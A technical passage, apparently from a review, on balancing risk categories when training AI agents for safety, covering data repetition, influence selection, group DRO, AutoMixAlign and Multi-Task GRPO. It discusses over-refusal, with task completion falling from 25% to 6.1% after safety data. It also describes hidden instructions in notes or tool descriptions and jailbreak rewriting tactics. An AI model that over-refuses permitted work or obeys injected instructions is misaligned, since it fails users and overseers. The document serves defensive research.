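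Results from supervised fine-tuning are much more favorable to repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They fixed training at 51,200 updates and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

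| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison shouldn't have favored repetition. Scores stopped improving around when a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples. For Qwen3-4B, further repetition did serious damage. They therefore suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop. Loss on held-out examples was a poor guide because it rose while the benchmark scores were still improving.

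Part of the gain came from Olmo3-7B learning to finish its answers. After one pass, it finished only 24% of them within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Developers usually start safety training from a model that can already finish its answers, so repetition will probably help them less.

Solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as correct ones in this study. Errors in safety data still matter, because a trajectory that switches off the alarm teaches the exact action the agent should avoid, while a failed mathematics solution still shows how to reason at length.

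The value of extra examples depended on the model that wrote them. In a separate experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on solutions from a weak teacher with 0.6 billion parameters or a stronger one with 8 billion. With 32 passes over the weak teacher's solutions, increasing their number from 200 to 800 lowered the share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved in at least one of several attempts from 54.0% to 49.5%. With 16 passes over the stronger teacher's solutions, increasing their number from 400 to 1,600 raised that share from 55.0% to 66.6%. A developer whose generator is weak at reasoning about physical danger might therefore do better to repeat the original 100 scenarios.

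Repetition can also help some skills while hurting others. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang et al., 2025) compared one and four passes over a large reasoning dataset when fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. The average score across seven benchmarks barely changed, from 46.9% to 46.7%, but the score on difficult mathematics problems rose from 27.9% to 32.3%, while the score on a general reasoning test fell from 65.5% to 59.2%.

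None of these studies trained an agent to be safe, and the fine-tuning studies repeated whole datasets instead of one category. Still, the studies suggest that using each physical safety scenario several times isn't wasteful, and that 20 times might be fine. Kopiczko and colleagues suspect that repetition brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining. If so, repetition could make an agent act on dangers it already recognizes, but it couldn't teach the agent that a particular gas is poisonous.

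### Four kinds of new scenario

A developer who does generate scenarios has to decide what should change. The table shows some options for the alarm scenario.

| Variant | Example | What it can teach | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The maintenance note makes the same request in different words | Not to depend on particular phrases | Gentler wording removes the danger |
| Changed tools or environment | The agent controls a laboratory's ventilation through shell commands | To recognize similar dangers elsewhere | The action is harmless in the new setting, but the old label remains |
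| Changed entry point | The user asks for the alarm to be switched off, or a tool's description says to do it | To resist the danger wherever it comes from | The demonstration keeps a response that only suited the original entry point |
| Matched safe and unsafe versions | One trajectory leaves the alarm on and another switches it off | Which action makes the difference | The two also differ in length or style |

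Paraphrases are the easiest option to produce and the least likely to need a new label. They also add the least, because an agent trained on 20 wordings of one maintenance note has still been trained on only one building. Changing the entry point can fill some of the empty combinations of risk source and failure mode described earlier, though it often requires a new response. The agent can ignore an instruction hidden in a note and continue the task, but if the user asks it to turn the alarm off, it has to refuse or find out why.

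*AgentDoG 1.5* systematically varies everything in the table except wording. Its pool for training guard models covers 5,973 tools and tool servers. For each trajectory, a planner chooses the tools and the exact point where the risk enters. The generator can then turn the same plan into an unsafe trajectory or a safe one, in which the agent might refuse, check the information or switch to a safer action. A guard model can learn from both versions, but a policy model should imitate only the safe one. The unsafe version could still serve as the rejected example in a preference pair.

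To avoid over-refusal, a policy model also needs harmless examples that resemble risky ones, such as a request to silence the alarm's low-battery reminder. In *AgentDoG 1.5*'s fine-tuning experiments, an agent trained only on benign data completed 25.0% of AgentDyn tasks when no attack was present. Adding the filtered safety data lowered this to 6.1%. On AgentDojo, however, the same data raised the completion rate from 36.1% to 42.5%, so safety data doesn't always make an agent less useful.

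The developers later continued training with reinforcement learning on groups of three related tasks. Each group had an ordinary task, a version with an attack hidden in the environment, and a malicious request. Task completion without attacks rose to 22.8% on AgentDyn and 53.0% on AgentDojo. The matched tasks may have helped, but the reward also counted task success, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

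### Which kinds of variety helped a chat model

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, tested several kinds of variety separately, using Llama-3.1-8B as a chat model without tools. They designed their pipeline to limit repetition. A language model invents a situation for each of 14 types of harm, then the sort of person who would be involved, and then other people connected to that person. It plays each character in turn and writes harmful requests they might make. A filter removes requests that share too much wording with earlier ones.

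To test the effect of vocabulary, the researchers compared 3,000 of these requests with two less varied sets of the same size. One set used simpler words for the same requests, and the other contained requests that closely resembled each other. Averaged over seven benchmarks, attacks succeeded 27% of the time before safety training, 19% after training on either of the less varied sets, and 12% after training on the original requests. Varied wording seems to help, at least for chat models, although rewriting the requests may have changed more than their vocabulary.

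One experiment tested the effect of variety in harm types by comparing training data from two of the 14 types with data from all 14. The model trained on the narrower data was somewhat safer on its two types and less safe on the others. This supports keeping every category in the pool, but it also shows that spreading a fixed number of examples across more types can make a model less safe on some of them.

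Varying the attack tactics, such as putting a request in the past tense or hiding it in code, had the largest effect. Wu and colleagues used the same requests to train three models, one on past-tense versions, one on versions from a single rewriting method called ReNeLLM, and one on a mixture of six methods. Average attack success fell from 37% before training to 24%, 20% and 10%, respectively. The mixture also protected better against past-tense requests than training on past-tense requests alone (3% attack success compared with 12%).

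The mixture may have worked better partly because its examples were harder, not only because they were more varied. The pipeline kept a rewritten request only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B's defenses, and Wu and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for the other two sets.

Zheng and colleagues' comparison of training on two versus eight risk sources is a partial counterpart for agents. Unlike in *TRIDENT*, the broader training helped even on the two shared sources. But the experiment varied only where the risk entered, and it trained guard models. A closer counterpart would train policy models on equal numbers of paraphrases, new environments and new entry points, all made from the same original scenarios.

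### Selecting about 1,000 examples by influence

Developers can generate many scenarios and train on only some of them. After softly balancing its guard data, *AgentDoG 1.5* cut the pool to roughly 1,000 examples by estimating how much each one would improve the guard's judgments. This selection method comes from *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The developers first write a small set of target questions about agent trajectories. Each question $q$ has a correct judgment $y_q^+$, which identifies the risk, and an incorrect one $y_q^-$, which misses it or plays it down. They then measure how strongly the guard already prefers the correct judgment:

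$$\pi_q = \frac{\bar{p}(y_q^+ \mid q)}{\bar{p}(y_q^+ \mid q) + \bar{p}(y_q^- \mid q)}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the probability the guard assigns to a judgment, adjusted for the judgment's length. If $\bar{p}$ is 0.6 for the correct judgment and 0.2 for the incorrect one, then $\pi_q$ is 0.75.

For each question, the developers compute the gradients of the loss on both judgments, $\bar{g}_q^+$ and $\bar{g}_q^-$. Averaging over all the questions in the set $Q$ gives a single direction:

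$$g_{\text{guard}} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q \left(\bar{g}_q^+ - \bar{g}_q^-\right)$$

Each training example $z$ then gets the score $s(z) = g_z^\top g_{\text{guard}}$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on that example. A high score means that a small training step on the example should make correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones. The developers keep the examples with the highest scores. (The original method also adjusts for the curvature of the loss. *AgentDoG 1.5* mentions curvature too, but its printed formula leaves the adjustment out.)

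Lin and colleagues tested the method on a private pool of about 2,000 safety examples, using Qwen3.5-4B as the guard model. Training on each selected subset they tried beat training on the full pool, and the best subset contained 40% of the examples. This is decent evidence that selection can improve a guard's overall F1 score, but not that it helps every category.

Using one direction for the whole pool could easily discard a rare category, because $\pi_q$ gives less weight to questions the guard tends to get wrong. Suppose there are 20 target questions for each of five risk categories, and $\pi_q$ is 0.25 for physical safety and 0.75 for the rest. Physical safety then has 7.7% of the total weight instead of 20%. If gradients were equally large in every category and orthogonal across categories, a physical safety example would score only a third as high as the others. If the developers keep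 only the top 1,000 examples, they could eliminate the category.

Lin and colleagues use this weighting because they expect behavior the model already tends toward to be easier to strengthen. That makes sense for getting the most improvement from a small budget, but it conflicts with the aim of improving the weakest category. They also warn that poorly chosen target questions can "exclude useful minority patterns" from the selected data.

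Gradients from different categories probably overlap, since recognizing a hidden instruction helps detect many kinds of harm. A guard could then lose most of its physical safety examples and still judge physical dangers well. The main text of *AgentDoG 1.5* doesn't show whether this happens. It charts the categories in the policy model's safety trajectories, but gives no category counts for the roughly 1,000 guard examples and no comparison with a random selection of the same size.

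Dai and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in general instruction tuning. They studied LESS, an influence method that ranks each example by its influence on whichever task it helps most, so it should be less likely to neglect a task than a single averaged direction. But even with equal numbers of target questions per task, influence scores were much larger for some tasks than for others. Questions about general knowledge dominated the selection, yet the model did no better on them than when trained on random data. On general reasoning, it scored 62.0%, compared with 65.0% when trained on random data.

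To correct this, they put the scores for every target question on the same scale, then choose examples one at a time. At each step, they pick the example whose influence on some target question most exceeds the average influence of the already chosen examples on that question. With 10% of the data, this method averaged 46.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 44.4% for LESS and 44.9% for random selection.

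A developer with labeled risk categories could more simply rank examples within each category and keep a fixed number from each. Comparing category counts before and after selection would at least show whether a category had disappeared.

### A test of repeated against fresh scenarios

A developer can compare repetition and generation directly by training several versions of the same agent. All of them get 2,000 physical safety draws and the same 8,000 draws from other categories:

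| Version | Physical safety scenarios | Uses of each |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | The 100 originals | 20 |
| Paraphrased | The 100 originals and 1,900 rewordings of them | 1 |
| Fresh | The 100 originals and 1,900 new situations | 1 |

The paraphrased version shows whether any benefit of fresh scenarios comes from new wording alone. All three versions should have the same mix of refusals, partial refusals and completed tasks, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of response type. The developer should also read a random sample of the generated scenarios to estimate how many are mislabeled.

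The test scenarios have to come from somewhere other than the generator. Otherwise, the model trained on newly generated scenarios could score higher just by learning patterns in the generator's output, such as the danger always appearing in the third tool result. People who haven't seen the original scenarios or the generator's instructions should write the test scenarios, preferably with different tools. The test set should also include harmless tasks.

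Results for guard models show why this independence matters. The data pipeline in *AgentDoG 1.5* builds on the one behind ATBench, and the guard's accuracy on ATBench rose by 8.4 points over the previous version. On R-Judge, a benchmark from other researchers, accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.2%. R-Judge left less room for improvement and the base model had also changed, so the difference doesn't prove that the guard learned patterns specific to the pipeline, but a developer would want to rule that out.

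About 200 dangerous test scenarios would be enough to detect a large difference. If the true unsafe rates were 30% and 20%, the measured gap would typically vary by about four percentage points from one test set to another. The developer should also train each version with several random seeds.

Testing all three versions on new scenarios from the generator is also worthwhile. If the fresh version beats the repeated version on those but not on the independently written ones, the generator needs more variety before it's worth producing more scenarios. If the fresh version beats the repeated version on both and the paraphrased version doesn't, the improvement probably came from the new situations. If the repeated version does as well as the others on the independent scenarios, the developer can keep the 100 originals and put the effort into checking them.

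## Objectives that protect the worst-performing category

Most of the methods so far fix each category's weight before training, so the developer has to guess which categories will need the most help. With a worst-category objective, the software repeatedly measures how well the model does on each category during training and shifts weight toward the ones where it does badly. The general method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), where a group can be any labeled part of the data, such as a risk category.

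### Minimizing the largest loss

Ordinary training minimizes an average of the losses on all categories. A worst-category objective minimizes the largest of them:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_k$ is the model's average loss on category $k$. Suppose one version of an agent has losses of 0.2 on privacy leakage, 0.3 on financial harm, 0.4 on system damage, 0.5 on misinformation and 1.2 on physical safety. Another version has a loss of 0.6 on all five. The first version has the lower average (0.52) and does better in four categories, but the second scores better under the worst-category objective because its largest loss is 0.6 rather than 1.2.

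That trade could be worthwhile for physical safety but bad for a category where failures are harmless. The objective ignores severity and frequency, so a loss of 1.2 on misinformation would have the same effect as a loss of 1.2 on physical safety.

Training on the maximum directly would be clumsy, since only one category would count at each step. Group DRO uses an equivalent form with a weight $q_k$ on each category:

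$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_k q_k L_k(\theta)$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest loss, so the two forms have the same solution. Training then alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Draw a batch with examples from every category and measure the loss on each.
2. Multiply each category's weight by $\exp(\eta L_k)$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move.
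3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model on the weighted loss, then start again with a new batch.

If the first agent above starts with equal weights of 20% and $\eta = 1$, one update changes the weights to about 13.5% for privacy leakage, 15% for financial harm, 16.5% for system damage, 18% for misinformation and 37% for physical safety. If the losses stayed the same, physical safety would have 94% of the weight after five updates. Normally its loss falls as the model trains on that category, and the weights level off.

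Real training runs have far more than five steps, so $\eta$ is usually much smaller. With $\eta = 0.01$, the same shift would take 500 updates. A small value also limits the effect of noisy measurements, which matters because a batch may contain only a few scenarios from each category.

### Strong regularization

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO on its own fails for large neural networks. Once a network fits every training example, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, its loss is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group to protect on the training data. The network may still do badly on new examples from some groups, but this can't be seen from the training losses.

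To fix this, they kept the network from fitting the training data so closely, either with a much stronger L2 penalty than usual or by stopping early. Combined with group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. This is consistent with Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, in which group DRO lost about ten points of worst-group accuracy with weak regularization and no early stopping.

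Computing group DRO's weights from training loss is a serious problem for a category with only 100 scenarios, because an agent can memorize them. Suppose its loss on the physical safety training scenarios falls to 0.05, while its loss on new ones stays at 1.2. Group DRO would then reduce the weight on physical safety, even though the agent is still dangerous there. The developer could compute the weights from held-out scenarios instead, but setting aside 20 of the 100 leaves 80 for training, and a loss measured on 20 scenarios is noisy.

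The language and image tasks in the study by Sagawa and colleagues were all classification problems. Agents are usually fine-tuned only briefly, which is a form of early stopping, so they may need less extra regularization than the networks in that study, but this is not a safe assumption for the smallest categories.

### Categories that can't be learned

The main objection to group DRO is that it can devote most of a training run to a category that won't improve. Suppose the agent refuses a certain type of maintenance request in half of the physical safety demonstrations and carries it out in the other half, with nothing in the scenarios to explain the difference. No model can predict that choice better than a coin flip, so its average loss on the choice is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss stays high however long the agent trains, so the category's weight keeps growing and the other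 categories' weights keep shrinking.

Good data can cause the same problem. As with focal loss, a demonstration can have a high loss just because there are many good ways to word it, even if the agent always does the safe thing.

The usual reply is to compare the model with a reference model and use the difference, called excess loss:

$$E_k = L_k(\theta) - L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier reasoning by He and colleagues for subtracting a reference model's loss. A model's loss comes from three sources: imperfect training, the limits of the model's design, and randomness in the data that no model could predict. The limits of the design matter little for large language models, so subtracting the loss of a very good reference model removes the unpredictable part and leaves roughly the amount the model can still improve.

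The table repeats the earlier update using excess loss. The reference model has a loss of 0.1 on each of four categories and 1.1 on physical safety.

| Risk category | Loss | Weight after one update | Reference loss | Excess loss | Weight after one update with excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | 0.2 | 13.5% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Financial harm | 0.3 | 15% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 19% |
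| System damage | 0.4 | 16.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 0.5 | 18% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Physical safety | 1.2 | 37% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 18% |

Physical safety no longer dominates, because the reference model does almost as badly on it. Misinformation now has the largest weight.

These weights depend on the reference model, though. If it memorized the 100 physical safety scenarios, including their contradictions, its loss on them might be 0.1, the same as on the other categories. Subtracting the same number from every loss doesn't change the weights, so physical safety would be back at 37%.

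The opposite error is more worrying for safety. A reference loss of 1.1 could mean that physical safety can't be learned, or only that 100 scenarios were too few to learn it from. With 2,000 good scenarios, the reference loss might be 0.3. Excess loss can't distinguish these cases, and in both it gives a dangerous category less weight. A high reference loss is therefore a good reason to read the scenarios and perhaps to generate more. Excess loss also doesn't correct for labels that are consistently wrong, since a reference model can learn those well.

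### AutoMixAlign

Corrado and colleagues built a complete training method around excess loss, for preference optimization with DPO. They start by training a separate specialist model on each task's dataset. Each specialist's loss on every example in its own dataset is then stored alongside the example. After that, they train a single generalist model to match all the specialists, using the objective

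$$\min_\theta \max_k \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{z \in D_k} \max\{L(\theta, z) - L(\theta_k, z),\, 0\}$$

Here $D_k$ is the dataset for task $k$, $z$ is one example and $\theta_k$ is the specialist for that task. The inner maximum clips the excess loss at zero, so an example stops affecting training once the generalist does at least as well on it as the specialist. Clipping also prevents good results on some examples from offsetting bad results on others. If the excess loss is 0.4 on one example and −0.4 on another, the plain average is zero but the clipped average is 0.2.

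The method comes in two versions. The reweighting version draws equally from all tasks and multiplies each task's loss by its current weight. The resampling version uses the weights as probabilities for drawing examples. Corrado and colleagues mix in a small equal share, so that no task disappears completely:

$$\alpha_k = (1-c)\,q_k + \frac{c}{K}$$

With their setting of $c = 0.1$ and five categories, each category would get at least 2% of the draws. The resampling version draws less data from tasks with low weights, so it divides each task's measured excess loss by that task's weight when updating the weights.

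If the loss is convex, the gap between either version's worst-task loss and the best possible one provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. A language model's loss isn't convex, so the proofs don't cover it.

### Results on three tasks

The experiments used Zephyr-7B, a chat model. In the largest of the three main setups, Corrado and colleagues trained it on one dataset each for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. IFEval and AlpacaEval measure helpfulness, MBPP and HumanEval measure coding, and the Toxigen column gives the percentage of responses that were not toxic.

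| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| All data combined | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| Equal draws from each task | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 42.7 | 12.3 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 96.7 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
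| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

Both versions have higher averages than the alternatives. The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.42%" is over equal draws, which did badly here. The gain over simply combining the data is 3.4 points. Corrado and colleagues trained only one model per method and setup, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

For anyone training for safety, the Toxigen results matter most. Reweighting had the best average but the worst safety score of any trained generalist, with about 4% toxic responses compared with 0.1% when all the data was combined. The method is meant to protect the worst task, but its adaptive weights seem to have traded some safety for helpfulness. With the weights fixed at equal values, only 0.5% of responses were toxic, but the AlpacaEval score was 9.7 instead of 17.8.

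This can happen because the objective protects the task with the largest excess loss, which isn't necessarily the one with the worst behavior. Elsewhere in their work, Corrado and colleagues choose which saved version of a model to evaluate by how often it gives the preferred response a higher probability, rather than by loss, because losses for different tasks are often on different scales.

Variants of the resampling version help to show where its gains came from:

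| Weights | Excess loss in model updates | Average | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Not used (ordinary loss) | 45.0 | 27.7 |
| Equal | Clipped | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| Adaptive | Unclipped | 51.4 | 48.6 |
| Adaptive | Clipped | 53.2 | 55.8 |

Clipping the excess loss recovered most of the difference even with equal weights. Adaptive weights without clipping did nearly as well on average, but left the model slightly worse at MBPP than before preference training. In that run, the generalist's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's after half a pass through the data, and Corrado and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. A developer who finds adaptive weights too complicated could therefore get much of the benefit by keeping equal weights and using clipping to stop training on each example once the model matches a good reference model.

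The other two setups each had two tasks. On helpfulness and coding, reweighting averaged 41.8, resampling 40.2, and combining the data 35.1. On helpfulness and harmlessness, equal draws scored 53.2, almost the same as reweighting (53.5) and resampling (53.8). An adaptive method may have little to improve when there are only two tasks and plenty of data.

### Eleven tasks

Reweighting and resampling differed much more when Corrado and colleagues tested them on eleven tasks. One task had 10,000 harmlessness examples, and the other ten each used the same 250 coding examples.

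Reweighting draws equally from every task, so one draw in eleven came from the harmlessness data. In a run of 12,500 draws, the model saw about 1,136 of the 10,000 harmlessness examples, and no weight on the loss could make up for the examples it never trained on. With reweighting, the Toxigen score peaked at 90%. Resampling soon drew far more of the harmlessness data and reached nearly 100%.

The test closely resembles the earlier example in which a developer splits privacy leakage into ten labels and so takes training away from everything else. Resampling by excess loss can partly undo that, because the ten labels lose weight once the model has learned them. But the test makes this unusually easy because its ten coding tasks were identical, so training on one taught the model all of them. That wouldn't be true of ten different privacy risks.

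In the eleven-task test, the dataset that needed more weight was also the large one, so giving it more weight brought in fresh examples that helped. Physical safety, the category that needs help in the invented pool, has only 100 scenarios. If its weight rose to 37%, resampling would use each scenario about 37 times in 10,000 draws instead of adding fresh ones, with the risks of repetition described earlier.

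### Scarce categories and their specialists

AutoMixAlign takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, because the specialists together need as many updates as the generalist. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so 20 risk categories would take no more computation than three if the total amount of data were the same.

Using specialists as the baseline is a bigger problem than the extra training they require. In DPO, the model starts as a copy of the frozen reference model, so every example starts with a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. At the start of training, the generalist's excess loss on a category is therefore roughly 0.69 minus the specialist's loss, so a category gets more weight the more its specialist learned.

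Corrado and colleagues trained their specialists for three passes with batches of 256. If physical safety had 100 preference pairs, that would mean about three updates in total. A specialist trained that briefly would still have a loss near 0.69, so the excess loss would be close to zero and the scarcest category would get almost no weight. Smaller batches and more passes would solve this, but a specialist trained for too long would memorize its 100 pairs. The developer would have to find an amount of training in between, ideally by testing the specialist on held-out scenarios.

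Each group in these experiments was a whole task, and all the harmlessness data formed one group. The results therefore don't show whether the method would balance physical safety against privacy leakage, or whether it would work for an agent that uses tools. Corrado and colleagues suggest that a language model could sort data into groups automatically, but a developer with labeled risk categories effectively has groups already.

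### Between the average and the worst case

A pure worst-category objective can make a model considerably worse on average for a small gain in its weakest category. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose a compromise between the two:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_k \mu_k L_k(\theta) + \chi \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

The fixed weights $\mu_k$ are the developer's target shares, and $\chi$ sets how much the worst category counts. The objective is ordinary training with those shares when $\chi = 0$ and group DRO when $\chi = 1$. In practice, each category's weight becomes $(1-\chi)\mu_k + \chi q_k$, where $q_k$ is the adaptive weight from before.

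With equal target shares and $\chi = 0.5$, each of the five categories would always have between 10% and 60% of the weight. After the update in the earlier example, physical safety would have 28% instead of 37%. This limits how much weight a badly labeled category can take from the others. AutoMixAlign's small equal share works the same way, with $\chi = 0.9$.

The value of $\chi$ can also change which model the objective favors. With equal target shares, the first section example's agent with uneven losses scores $0.52 + 0.68\chi$, and its agent with a loss of 0.6 in every category scores 0.6. The objective therefore favors the uneven agent when $\chi$ is below about 0.12. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ open. That choice is a judgment about how much average performance a developer would give up to improve the weakest category.

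The method was designed for groups of people with different preferences. It applies group DRO to DPO or to a related method, identity preference optimization. It also divides each group's loss by the group's size so small groups aren't at a disadvantage.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the worst-group method on artificial data with two groups, which let them separate the effects of size and difficulty. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size came fairly close to the worst-group method. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weights had no effect, while the worst-group method reduced the largest loss. Its advantage was greatest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. If the same holds for risk categories, a developer needs an adaptive method mainly when the weak categories are hard to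 learn, since fixed weights are nearly as good when those categories are only scarce.

They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the worst-group method lowered the largest loss and narrowed the gap between groups. Most of the extra weight went to two groups on which the model was already weak before preference training. These were Egypt and Japan, if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions compared with 309 for China. The weakest group would then have been one of the largest, which fits the earlier doubts about whether scarce data causes weak performance.

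Ramesh and colleagues mention helpful and harmful requests as another possible grouping, but their experiments covered only opinions and artificial data. They also cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who had earlier applied weighted group losses to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data when training a reward model. Bai and colleagues treated all the harmlessness data as a single group, as AutoMixAlign does.

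If the groups are balanced and about equally difficult, Ramesh and colleagues expect a worst-category method to have no significant advantage over ordinary preference optimization. A developer can first check for a gap with little extra work by training normally and measuring the unsafe rate in each category on enough scenarios to rule out chance. If there is no gap, the developer can skip the worst-category method.

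### Weighting by reward in reinforcement learning

Loss is an even less suitable signal in reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO scores each attempt at a scenario relative to the other attempts, so the scores are all zero when every attempt is unsafe and also when every attempt is safe. A category where the agent always fails can therefore look the same as one where it always succeeds.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the weights from each task's average reward, which does differ between failure and success. The model still trains on the usual GRPO objective.

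When the researchers weighted three reasoning tasks by reward alone, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst and stayed there until another fell behind. One of the tasks, an arithmetic game called Countdown, got almost no training for most of the run.

To prevent this, they also count how fast each task is improving. Each task gets a score

$$s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

where $J_k$ is its average reward, $I_k$ is the change in its GRPO objective after the latest update, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Tasks with scores below the current weighted average gain weight, and tasks above it lose weight.

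For example, suppose physical safety has an average reward of 0.3 and is improving by 0.05 per update, while misinformation has a reward of 0.4 and isn't improving. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their scores are 0.11 and 0.08, so misinformation gains weight relative to physical safety. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 0.35 and 0.40, so physical safety gains weight instead. Increasing $\lambda$ shifts weight from tasks that have stalled toward the task with the lowest reward, bringing the objective close to a pure worst-task objective.

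Increasing a category's weight helps only if its scenarios produce a training signal. When all attempts at a scenario get the same reward, the model learns nothing from it, and this happens much more often in some tasks than in others. By the earlier calculation for eight attempts per scenario, a category where the agent acts unsafely 95% of the time has mixed results on only about 34% of its scenarios, compared with 99% for a category where it does so half the time. If the two categories were sampled equally, the harder one would supply only about a quarter of the useful scenarios.

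Multi-Task GRPO therefore discards the uninformative prompts and keeps drawing until the informative ones match the intended weights or it reaches a fixed limit. It also estimates how many prompts each task will lose and draws extra in advance. For the harder category above, it would draw about three times as many scenarios as it needs.

### Results on reasoning tasks

In the main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Zebra logic puzzles about matching people to properties, and ARC pattern puzzles. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with DAPO, a variant that also replaces uninformative prompts but doesn't control how many replacements each task gets.

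| Training | Accuracy on the worst task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with equal weights and controlled replacement | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method, with both adaptive weights and controlled replacement, reached 58.8% on the worst task at $\lambda = 0.25$, and its average accuracy was no lower than DAPO's.

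Adaptive weights therefore account for a fairly small part of the gain over ordinary GRPO. Replacing uninformative prompts while keeping the tasks equal raised worst-task accuracy by 24 points, and adaptive weights added another four. On their own, adaptive weights helped the worst task but lowered the average by eight points. One reason is that they didn't take full effect, since ARC had an average weight of about 80% in that run but made up only about 45% of the useful examples. If a weak category doesn't respond to a higher weight in reinforcement learning, the developer should first check how many of the category's scenarios produce mixed rewards.

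The same pattern held on nine tasks (easy, medium and hard versions of the original three). With $\lambda = 1.2$, the full method reached 46.3% on the worst task, about 16 points above GRPO and six above DAPO. Raising $\lambda$ helped the worst task but lowered average accuracy. With small values of $\lambda$, the model did better than DAPO on hard tasks and worse on easy ones. Training on the task families one after another reached at most 41.1% on the worst task, and the model partly forgot the earlier families.

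Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a mixture of mathematics, ARC and science questions, reached 37.6% on its worst task with $\lambda = 0.2$ and 33.1% with $\lambda = 0.05$, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO. Despite the extra sampling, training matched DAPO's final worst-task score after about 5.5 hours instead of 13.3.

Software can check the answers to all of these tasks. For agents, a language model often judges whether an attempt was safe. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how well their method works with rewards that can't be verified.

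Unlearnable categories are arguably a worse problem here than with excess loss, because Multi-Task GRPO gives the most weight to tasks with low rewards and no improvement, and a broken judge can produce both. If the judge marks every attempt unsafe, they all get the same reward, and the software wastes time drawing replacements until it reaches its limit. If the judge marks attempts at random, the rewards are mixed, so the category takes up a growing share of training and teaches the agent nothing useful.

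A developer could subtract a reference agent's reward from the agent's reward in each category, using a reference agent trained only on that category, much as excess loss subtracts a reference model's loss. This would help when the judge's verdicts are random, because the reference agent would score no better, but it would require more training runs. A simpler precaution is to cap each category's weight and treat a category that stays at the cap as a possible data problem. Reading 20 or 30 attempts from that category alongside the judge's verdicts should show fairly quickly whether the problem comes from the agent or the judge.

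## Training order and sampling by failure during reinforcement learning

The best mixture of scenarios changes during reinforcement learning. Scenarios that teach an agent the most at the start can become useless once the agent handles them safely every time. Others are useless at first because the agent always fails at them, and start to help only when it sometimes succeeds. The simplest way to adjust the mixture is to draw more scenarios from the categories where the agent fails most, but with GRPO this can waste much of the training run.

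### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

Suppose a safe attempt earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. GRPO gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one attempt in eight is safe, it scores 2.65 and the others score −0.38, so the update strongly favors the safe one. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for those where, as described earlier, identical rewards make every score zero.

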